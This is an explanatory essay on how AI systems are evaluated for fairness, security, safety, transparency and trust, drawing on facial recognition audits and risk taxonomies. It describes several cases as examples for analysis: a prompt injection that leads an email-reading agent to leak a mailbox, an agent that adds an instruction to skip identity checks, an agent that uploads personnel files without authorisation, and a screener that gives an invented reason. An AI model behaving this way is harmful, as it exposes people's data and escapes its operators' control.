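# Evaluating AI Systems Beyond Bias and Misinformation: Trust, Security, Safety, Fairness and Transparency

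## What it means to evaluate an AI system for a concern

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks for which people ordinarily need intelligence, such as recognising a face or drafting a letter. Evaluating one means checking systematically how well it performs, what it can do, where it is vulnerable or what effects it may have, either before or after people start using it. This is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

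In the late 2010s, the two main worries about AI systems were that they treated some social groups worse than others and that they would help spread falsehoods. Researchers, companies and governments now also evaluate systems under broader categories of concern, including security, safety, fairness, transparency and trust. Each category covers a group of harms a system might cause or qualities it ought to have. Evaluators can't test a category directly, so they first have to turn it into a claim specific enough to check.

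### One case: a face search for the police

When police in the UK have a picture of an unknown suspect, from a doorbell camera for example, they can search the Police National Database for a matching face. The software compares the picture with photographs police have taken of people in custody, and returns a list of likely candidates, each with a similarity score. Whoever configures the search can set a threshold, and the software drops every candidate who scores below it.

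Evaluating the software means checking whether it finds the right person when their photograph is on file, returns nobody when it is not, and does both equally well regardless of who is pictured. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this for the Home Office, the interior ministry, and published the results as *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a collection of about 180,000 real custody images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in the collection and 3,914 for people who did not.

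With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. That figure covers only people who were on file. When someone is not on file, software with no threshold still returns a list of strangers. So the laboratory set a threshold of 0.8 and counted how often a search for an absent person still produced a candidate. This happened in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Black women had the highest rate, 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of searches, and in 87% when that person was Black.

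These scores inform the decision about where to set the threshold. Police chiefs had already faced that decision a year earlier, after a previous review by the laboratory. Wilding and Boffey reconstruct what happened from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In September 2024 the chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, so they ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that gave a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That fall does not show how many good leads the police lost, since a higher threshold removes both right and wrong candidates. The scores show how many missed suspects and false matches to expect at each threshold, but somebody still has to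 decide how many false matches to accept to avoid missing a suspect.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage to someone or something. A hazard is a possible source of damage, and risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The laboratory's rate of false matches measures a hazard rather than harm. A false match endangers a stranger who looks like the person in the doorbell picture and whose custody photograph is on file. Harm begins when officers question or arrest that stranger.

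How often they do so is unclear. The police documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a wrong match. Police ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, so even a low rate could affect many people. The risk therefore remains unmeasured, even though the hazard has been measured.

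Under the laboratory's criteria, a system counts as equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to people where police use the system. An evaluator cannot apply the last criterion by looking at the software alone.

### Model, product and setting

An AI model is the program that turns an input into an output. In this case, the model is a matching algorithm from the company Cognitec. A product, which Bengio and colleagues call a "system", is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable. Here those parts are the photograph collection, the threshold and the search tool. The setting is the product's purpose and the technical and institutional surroundings in which people use it.

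The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test describes how police searches differ from the laboratory test. Forces search a database of about 19 million custody images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test collection, about 25,000 times a month. A larger collection contains more strangers who might resemble the person in the picture. The Home Office also points to human checks, which on this view can keep the algorithm's bias from affecting the public. A trained operator and then an investigating officer review the candidates, and both must treat a match as intelligence to follow up, never as evidence.

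That may be so, but it is a claim about the setting, and the laboratory had expressly left the officers' checks out of its test. Police inspectors examined those checks in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and that in a small number of cases officers "relied too heavily" on the results. Some users had also uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, whereas the laboratory's photographs were generally good. These findings do not make the laboratory's figures for the model wrong, but the Home Office's reassurance depended on how people used the model.

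The government has likewise responded at more than one level. The Home Office changed the model by buying a new algorithm, which it says can be configured to show no significant difference between groups. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government also promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog, which would change the setting in which police use the model.

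### Why bias and misinformation came first

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known early evaluations for bias, also examined face analysis. It tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that developers use to compare their systems, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A program could score well on such a set while failing often on darker faces, so they built a more balanced set and reported errors separately for each combination of gender and skin type. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

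*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, whose programs the first study had named, all released new versions within seven months and cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, still had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. These results are consistent with publicity causing the improvement but do not prove it, since the companies may have differed in other ways. They also help explain why bias became a model for evaluation generally. Outsiders could measure it with photographs and access to the product, and companies could use the results to reduce it.

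Concern about misinformation, by contrast, began as a forecast. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, fearing that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. It published the rest in stages over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI and its partners used that time to watch online forums for signs of misuse, study whether people and software could recognise machine-written text, and test the model for bias.

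Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but no evidence of direct misuse in public forums, and the people discussing it showed little technical skill. They cautioned that well-funded groups, such as those working for states, are hard to observe. The absence of visible misuse over nine months was therefore weak evidence of what such groups were doing, and even weaker evidence of how later models would be used.

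Bias and misinformation were natural concerns for the systems of the time. A face classifier sorted people, which could be unfair, and GPT-2 wrote text, which could mislead. Neither program could send an email or change a file by itself. But other problems had already appeared where a model had become a product. Solaiman and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users fed it offensive phrases until it posted offensive messages itself, and Microsoft withdrew it. Solaiman and colleagues thought the same attack was unlikely against GPT-2, because it was a bare model without a public interface that learned from its users.

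### What the two concerns leave out

Many current AI systems are agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions through tools such as a web browser or a mail account. For example, an attacker could email a company whose agent reads its mail, and hide in the message an instruction to forward the mailbox. If the agent follows the instruction, the attacker gets the company's data. Tests for bias and misinformation would not catch this failure, because the agent made no false statement and treated no social group worse than another.

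An agent can also do something nobody asked for, and an attack can lead it to do so. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent improves another by rewriting its instructions. The experimenters tampered with the practice tasks so that they involved websites whose identities had not been independently verified. The agent doing the rewriting responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the identity check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on untampered tasks.

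AI systems can also make decisions that nobody can explain. If a bank's model refuses a loan and the bank cannot give the reason, the applicant has nothing to contest, even if the refusal was correct. In other cases, organisations withhold information they have. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year when Emily Keaney of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, wrote in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

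Finally, a user may rely on a system too much, as some of the investigators did. Bengio and colleagues call this tendency automation bias. The bias is the user's rather than the system's, and a more accurate model may make it worse by giving the user fewer chances to catch a mistake.

### Five categories of concern

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups, or in what they gain or lose from it. Pu and colleagues add that neither high overall accuracy nor equal numbers are enough to establish fairness. For example, the police software's 99.91% accuracy did not establish that it was fair.

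Security means protecting a system, its data and its users against deliberate attack. Someone who copied the custody photographs, or slipped a doctored one into the database, would be breaching security.

Safety is freedom from intolerable risk of harm, including harm that no attacker intends. Writers distinguish it from security in different ways. Bengio and colleagues define safety to include protection from harm caused by malicious misuse as well as malfunction, and security as resistance to technical interference. By these definitions, a fraudster who gets a chatbot to write a convincing scam exposes a safety problem, while a thief who steals its source code exposes a security problem.

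Transparency is the extent to which the relevant people can find out how a system was built, how it works and what it has done. It includes the reasons for a particular output and the facts an organisation chooses to disclose.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. The two often differ, as when an officer trusts a poor match or ignores a good one. Many frameworks use "trustworthiness" to cover every desirable property. Pu and colleagues cite a list of seven characteristics from NIST, the US standards institute, and a list of eight dimensions from TrustLLM, a framework for language models. Both lists count fairness and transparency as parts of trustworthiness. Trust in the sense of willingness to rely on a system is the only one of the five concerns that exists in the user's mind, so testing the software alone cannot measure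 it.

Fairness includes bias, a systematic skew in a system's outputs, but how people use a system can also disadvantage others. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the mix of people police search for affects who appears in the lists of possible matches. Even if an algorithm had identical error rates for every group, one group would face more false matches if police searched for its members more often.

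Misinformation can involve several of the five concerns. A chatbot that invents a drug dose raises a safety problem. If an attacker has instead planted a false dose in a source the chatbot consults, there is also a security problem. In both cases the harm depends on whether the reader believes the answer, which is a matter of trust. OpenAI had trust in mind when it released GPT-2 in stages, partly to give the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

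Even with a wider set of categories, an evaluation may not cover the old ones. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems, leaving out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these concerns comes from reviews of published frameworks, conceptual analysis and proof, controlled tests, audits of what developers disclose, studies of people, records of incidents, expert judgement and legal texts. Fairness evaluations rely on proofs about which definitions can be satisfied at the same time, and on controlled comparisons like the two face studies. Security evaluations rely on tests in which someone attacks the system. Safety evaluators test what a model could do or help others to do, and rely on expert judgement for severe harms that have not yet happened. Transparency evaluations rely mainly on disclosure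 audits, and trust evaluations on surveys and experiments with users.

An evaluation in any category is only as reliable as its evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in controlled testing, meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real-world use. Incident records do cover real-world use and are relevant to all five categories, but they contain only what somebody noticed and reported. The police forces' count of no wrongful arrests, for example, may omit cases that nobody noticed or reported.

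## Taxonomies built by reviewing published lists of risks

A taxonomy is an ordered set of categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. Researchers, companies and public bodies have published dozens of taxonomies of AI risks, mostly since 2020, and many authors began by reading earlier lists and rearranging them. The three main designs are lists of the qualities a good system has, lists of the harms people suffer, and lists of the causes of risks.

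Suppose an employer uses a language model to score job applications, and it gives lower scores to applicants from one ethnic group. When a recruiter asks why it rejected one woman, its response is that she has never managed staff, although her résumé lists six years as a manager. An evaluator who checked only for bias and misinformation would catch both problems. The taxonomy determines what else the evaluator looks for.

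### Lists of qualities

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: safety; fairness, which includes managing harmful bias; protection of privacy; validity and reliability; security and resilience; explainability and interpretability; and accountability and transparency. The US government has since called on NIST to revise the framework. NIST wrote it through workshops and public consultation, and borrowed from existing policy. According to Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, NIST's draft taxonomy was inspired by the OECD's AI principles, the EU's ethics guidelines and a US executive order.

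An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU guidelines. The group derived four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) from the fundamental rights in EU law, and in 2019 turned these principles into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

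The NIST list and the EU experts' list both go beyond bias and misinformation to privacy, security and accountability. The EU list also includes human control and the environment. Neither has a heading for misinformation. A false answer counts as a failure of validity on NIST's list and as a failure of technical robustness on the EU's, which includes accuracy under that heading.

An evaluator using NIST's list would fault the résumé screener on fairness and also on explainability, since the résumé contradicts the explanation. One using the EU list would also ask whether the recruiter can overrule the model and whether the applicant can challenge the result. The main advantage of a list of qualities is that developers can ask these questions before anyone uses the system. But words like "fair" don't specify who loses what when a system falls short, or how large a shortfall is acceptable.

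### Lists of harms

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one of the most cited lists of harms in 2021 and revised it in 2022. They drew on computer science, linguistics and the social sciences, and separated risks that people had already observed from risks they only anticipated. The 2022 version has six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
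- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms, such as trusting a chatbot too far because it sounds human
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Weidinger's list covers only language models. Shelby and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 papers on algorithmic systems in general and found five types of harm. Representational harms demean or stereotype a group. Allocative harms deprive people of opportunities or resources, and quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms include abuse and violations of privacy, while social system harms affect politics, culture or the environment. This scheme divides what people usually call bias into separate harms, and a test for one may not reveal another. The face classifiers in *Gender Shades* worked badly for darker-skinned women, which is a quality-of-service harm,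 whereas the résumé screener denies people jobs, which is an allocative harm.

Abercrombie and colleagues built their taxonomy from reported events as well as the literature. Their working group of more than 25 volunteers drew on over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public record compiled from media, legal and research reports. They also surveyed about 50 of the repository's users, compared earlier taxonomies and consulted outside experts. Between February and April 2024, members classified 39 incidents in nine rounds, making over 1,000 annotations and rewriting definitions where they disagreed. The resulting taxonomy lists 69 specific harms under nine types: autonomy; physical; psychological; reputational; financial and business; human rights and civil liberties; societal and cultural; political and economic; and environmental.

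Several of these harms have little to do with a model's output. The environmental harms include carbon emissions, electronic waste and the water used to cool data centres. The societal harms include job losses and the exploitation of underpaid workers who help build the systems. The political and economic harms include concentration of power, and the financial harms include monopolisation. A company could cause all of these with a model that answered every question correctly and treated every group alike. An evaluator would need electricity bills, employment contracts and market data to find them.

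The autonomy heading covers the loss of a person's ability to make informed decisions, but also identity theft, the misuse of copyrighted work and the loss of control over one's name or likeness.

In the résumé case, the rejected applicant suffers discrimination, which is a human rights harm, and loses an opportunity, which is a financial harm. The model's claim that she has never managed staff may also count as reputational harm, because the definition of defamation includes creating a false perception of someone. Abercrombie and colleagues confine "loss of right to due process" to the administration of justice, so a private employer's decision would not count.

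They also ask annotators to mark each harm as actual or potential. A harm is actual only if a public source explicitly states that it happened, and an applicant who never learns why she was turned down is unlikely to appear in one. No one outside the working group had tested the categories when the taxonomy came out, so it is uncertain whether others would apply them the same way.

### Lists by cause

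*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, classifies dangerous AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, when people start using them, and by whether the danger came from outside the system or arose within it. The outside causes are someone's intention, someone's mistake and the environment. Someone who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, for example, creates a danger on purpose after deployment.

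The résumé screener's low scores could have more than one cause. The developer may have mistakenly trained the model on past hiring decisions that disfavoured the group, or the employer may have deliberately instructed it to prefer other applicants after deployment. An evaluator would have to inspect the training data to find the first cause and the employer's instructions to find the second, and correcting one would not correct the other. But a list organised by cause does not show who is hurt or how badly, so a rejected applicant and a patient who takes a wrong dose could fall into the same category.

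### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Comparing taxonomies is hard because the same word can mean different things in each. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects the published lists in one database and sorts their entries by both cause and effect. The project is based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland.

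In April 2024 they searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for work in English on frameworks or taxonomies of AI risk. The search, along with references, citations and suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions which documents to show next. They stopped after 7,945, once several conditions suggested that few relevant documents remained.

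This shortcut nearly missed a paper that the reviewers already knew to be important, because the software had ranked it several thousand places further down the list. The reviewers switched to a different ranking model, which brought the paper up almost at once, and then rechecked documents they had rejected. Some relevant taxonomies may still be among the 9,343 documents that nobody screened.

The reviewers read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025, people had recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. Of these, 25 are peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 8 conference papers and 15 reports, and all but five appeared after 2020. The team copied out all 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk in them.

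Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by effect, starting with Weidinger's six areas and changing them wherever entries did not fit. These entries were most often about the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or weak governance. The revised scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and 1,506 of the entries (87%) fit it. The paper's supplement gives the share of frameworks that mention each domain and subdomain, and each domain's share of the entries.

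| Domain | Subdomains (share of frameworks) | Frameworks | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%); toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | Compromised privacy (56%); security vulnerabilities and attacks (34%) | 67% | 13% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information (37%); pollution of the information ecosystem (16%) | 47% | 5% |
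| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) | 73% | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%); loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) | 52% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits (41%); inequality and worse jobs (44%); devaluation of human effort (32%); competitive dynamics (21%); governance failure (27%); environmental harm (38%) | 77% | 19% |
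| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones (49%); dangerous capabilities (26%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency or interpretability (30%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks (7%) | 78% | 26% |

Bias is still among the most common concerns, but misinformation is the least common of the seven domains. Transparency appears here only within the system safety domain, and trust only as misplaced trust within the human-computer interaction domain.

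The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. An evaluator who relied on a single published list would probably overlook most of what other authors consider a risk. This is the strongest practical argument for the repository. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a product's design.

For causes, the team adapted Yampolskiy's scheme over three rounds. Coders asked whether a human or an AI system caused the risk (entity), whether it was an expected result of pursuing a goal (intent), and whether it arose before or after deployment (timing). They chose "other" where the answer was mixed or unclear. They could apply the scheme to 1,480 entries (86%):

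- **Entity:** AI 42%, human 38%, other 20%
- **Intent:** intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30%
- **Timing:** before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25%

The most common combination was a human intentionally causing harm after deployment (18%), followed by an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment (14%).

These figures describe how authors write about risks, because the coders followed each document's wording and did not infer causes. If one document says that a screening model discriminates against applicants and another says that its developers chose skewed data, the coders count the same bias once as AI-caused and once as human-caused. The shares are too weak a basis for designing regulatory interventions, which is how Slattery and colleagues propose to use them, with training requirements for risks that humans cause and technical standards for those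 that AI systems cause.

### What a count of mentions measures

A review of published lists can't include a risk that nobody has listed. Only 7% of the frameworks mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues treat this low coverage as a gap to fill, which seems right, since most of the frameworks they reviewed concern language models and not agents. Their selection rules may have created other gaps, because they excluded work in languages other than English, taxonomies for a single industry and documents about a single category of risk. The last rule would exclude security papers that cover only attacks on AI systems, so the 34% figure for security may understate how much attention it gets.

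The shares of entries also depend on how finely each author divides a subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added in April 2025 brought in about 600 new categories, while nine added that December brought in about 200. Multi-agent risks and lack of transparency each account for 3% of the entries, although four times as many frameworks mention transparency. Repetition also matters, because an idea that its authors publish three times counts as three frameworks. Weidinger is the first author of three of the 74 documents, and the 2021 and 2022 versions of the list cover exactly the same 13 subdomains.

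None of these counts measures harm. Environmental harm appears in 38% of frameworks and dangerous capabilities in 26%, but that does not make environmental harm more likely or more severe. The repository does not estimate the likelihood or severity of each risk. For that, readers need later work in which experts rated the 24 subdomains, or studies that code real incidents.

A further difficulty is that risks overlap. Slattery and colleagues accept that many belong in several domains, yet the coders had to put each entry in the one that fitted best. They reserved the misinformation domain for falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently and put deliberate disinformation under malicious actors, which partly explains why misinformation looks so rare. An entry about the résumé screener's invented reason could go under false information, lack of transparency or, if the recruiter believed the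 reason, overreliance, but it would be counted under only one of them.

The domains also mix harms such as discrimination, hazards such as dangerous capabilities, and causes such as competition between developers, which could lead to almost any of the others. One person coded each entry, discussing it with the team where necessary, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way. The numbering also differs between sources. In the journal article, subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons, but on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it covers fraud.

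### The divide between ethics and safety

In Slattery and colleagues' coding, Weidinger's 2022 list and those of Shelby and Abercrombie each cover all of the seven domains except system safety. By contrast, a 2023 survey of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, covers only system safety.

The two groups of researchers are usually called AI ethics and AI safety. People in AI ethics mostly study injustice and other harms from systems already in use. People in AI safety mostly try to anticipate how increasingly capable systems could fail, help someone do damage or escape human control. The groups compete for money and government attention, so the dispute affects which risks get evaluated.

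Critics on the ethics side argue that talk of existential threats distracts from people whom AI is harming now. In 2022, some also argued that fears of losing control assume systems that work far better than deployed ones often do, an argument that depends on the systems of that time. Some on the safety side reply that their critics deny what AI can do, or work on problems that matter little to humanity's long-term future. Abercrombie and colleagues took a position in this dispute by deliberately limiting their taxonomy to near-term risks and documented harms. This makes each entry easier to verify, but a severe harm can't be listed until it has happened or come close to happening.

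Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tried to map AI ethics and AI safety onto each other. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers, the full output of that field's two main conferences since 2018, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They built a taxonomy of risks for each field, with 60 detailed categories for ethics and 56 for safety. One author then labelled every paper twice, once with its own field's categories and once with both sets combined.

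Some concerns appeared almost exclusively in one field. Ethics researchers wrote about environmental inequity, algorithmic management of workers, data collection without consent, and the lack of any way to contest automated decisions. Safety researchers wrote about systems that improve themselves, collusion between AI systems, and tampering with the reward signals that guide a system's learning. Both fields worried about models nobody can interpret, unsound benchmarks, poor data transparency, weak governance, and malicious use, though often for different reasons. With benchmarks, for example, ethics researchers focused on fair outcomes, while safety researchers wanted to measure misuse and capabilities that people may be unable to control.

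An ethics researcher studying the résumé screener might ask whether the rejected applicant can use the explanation she receives. A safety researcher might ask why the model's stated reasoning does not match how it reached its score, since that mismatch makes the model harder to monitor.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how far each ethics or safety paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without connecting them, 59 connected them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field (1.48% against 0.34%).

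Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their 95.4% also includes papers that keep to their own subject. Someone who writes about a narrow technical problem and never mentions the other field may not have refused anything. The scores are also less certain than the final agreement figures suggest. When the researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements.

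Papers that connect the two fields most often discuss whose values an AI system should follow and how it can learn them, and rarely discuss engineering. None of the 59 papers that connected the fields dealt with robustness against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

That is a serious gap, because a safeguard against one risk can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who found that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had biased the models against marginalised groups. They also cite a mathematical proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. An evaluator who tests a safeguard only against the risk it was designed to reduce will miss such side effects.

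## Where safety ends and security begins

A company asks an AI agent to summarise its personnel files. While looking something up, the agent opens a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the files to an outside address, and it sends them. At another company, an agent doing the same job can't open the files because their format is too old, so it uploads them to a free conversion website. Nobody has told it to do this, and nobody is attacking it. In both cases, private files end up with strangers.

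A taxonomy that lists safety and security separately needs a rule for classifying each of these leaks. Researchers and government agencies have proposed several rules, which all classify the planted instruction the same way but differ on the upload.

### Accidents and adversaries

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two fields by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

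They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The recipient repeats the calculation, and a different result means noise has corrupted the message. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. Detecting that requires a code that depends on a secret key.

By this test, the planted instruction is a security problem and the upload is a safety problem. Dividing the two by intent also makes some deliberate misuse, such as tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code, a security problem, although the *International AI Safety Report* classes it under safety. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions.

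Intent can be hard to establish. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) points out that some people give AI systems hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, citing Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. The wording of a rule also doesn't show whether it is a safety or a security requirement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) explains that the same constraint can be either, depending on the source of risk. For example, "Never send personnel files outside the company" guards against both attackers and the agent's own mistakes.

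Some definitions also mix the cause of an incident with the kind of damage it does. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, classes undesirable behaviour that can harm users or organisations under safety, and adversarial threats and misuse under security. The upload is a safety problem by this definition, but the paper lists data exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, as a security risk.

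### Society's standard and the owner's policy

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) asks whose standard a system has to meet. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines safety as freedom from risk that is intolerable under society's current values. Singhal adds the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, and never of a single component.

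Security in computing commonly means enforcing a policy that divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. Any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach. The owner writes the policy and often applies it to one component. Safety work can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change, but security work has to continue because attackers adapt.

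If both companies forbid sending personnel files outside, both agents have breached the policy and both leaks are security failures. Whether the agents are safe to use is a separate question, which depends on how often files leak, how much the leaks hurt employees, and whether society would accept that risk. Singhal's test is therefore better for classifying claims about a system than for classifying incidents. For example, "the agent stayed within its permissions" is a security claim, and "leaks are rare and mild enough to tolerate" is a safety claim.

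The result also depends on what the owner's policy says. If the second company's policy had allowed conversion websites, the upload would not have been a breach, but it could have harmed the employees just as much. Singhal calls these contrasts consistent with drawing the line by intent, but the upload shows that the two can lead to different results.

### Source and target

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces a third test, based on the role the AI system plays. This voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' term for AI.

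A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policy can be implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. According to the agencies, an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or some information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

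The upload is therefore a control incident if it is significant and the company had at least an implicit rule against it. Obeying the planted instruction is a cybersecurity incident, since it jeopardises the confidentiality of information without lawful authority. The agencies count obeying an attacker's instruction as instructed behaviour, so they would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

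The upload probably counts as a cybersecurity incident too, because the US legal definition the agencies quote doesn't require an attacker. They accept that one event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, for example, may cause only a control incident.

The role test can't separate the two leaks without relying on the intent test. In both, the agent sends the files, so it is the source in the ordinary sense, and the files are the target. The leak caused by the planted instruction falls outside the control category only because the category's definition includes the word "uninstructed", and whether that word applies depends on whether an adversary was involved.

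| Test | Planted instruction | Unprompted upload |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Security | Safety |
| Reference point | Security breach if the owner's policy forbids it; whether the overall risk is tolerable is a separate safety question | Same answer |
| Role | Cybersecurity incident, not primarily a control incident | Control incident, and probably a cybersecurity incident too |

The disagreement over the upload matters when an organisation covers only safety or only security. When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that a focus on harms with a clear perpetrator would neglect malfunctions. Such a focus could also miss the upload, which has no perpetrator.

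### Is frontier safety really security?

Leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they set capability thresholds and promise safeguards for any model that crosses one. Singhal uses the reference test to argue that most of what these documents call safety is really security.

The argument is that developers write the thresholds themselves, apply them to the model and its immediate controls, and judge the safeguards by whether the model stays inside the boundary. Even for biological and chemical weapons, they assess what the model can do and how tightly they have contained it, but do not show that society would accept the remaining risk. Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. Singhal compares this to a gun in a locked safe. The gun is secure, but society's safety from guns depends on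 the laws, training and norms that govern the people who hold them.

Singhal agrees that enforcing a boundary, such as restricting a model's access to dangerous tools, can still lower risk. Singhal's claim is about definitions and leaves open how effective such restrictions are. In both leaks, the files would not have reached strangers if software outside the model had limited the agents' connections to a list of approved addresses. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend such a list where possible. But it would not establish that the remaining risk is tolerable, since an agent could still send one employee's file to the wrong colleague.

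Singhal also considers the objection that the frameworks already assess the risks of deployment and the harm that might remain after safeguards. Singhal replies that the developer still chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. This criticism is fair, but it is largely about who decides. If a regulator adopted the same threshold after consulting the public, the reference point would move from the developer's policy towards society's standard, even though the model had not changed.

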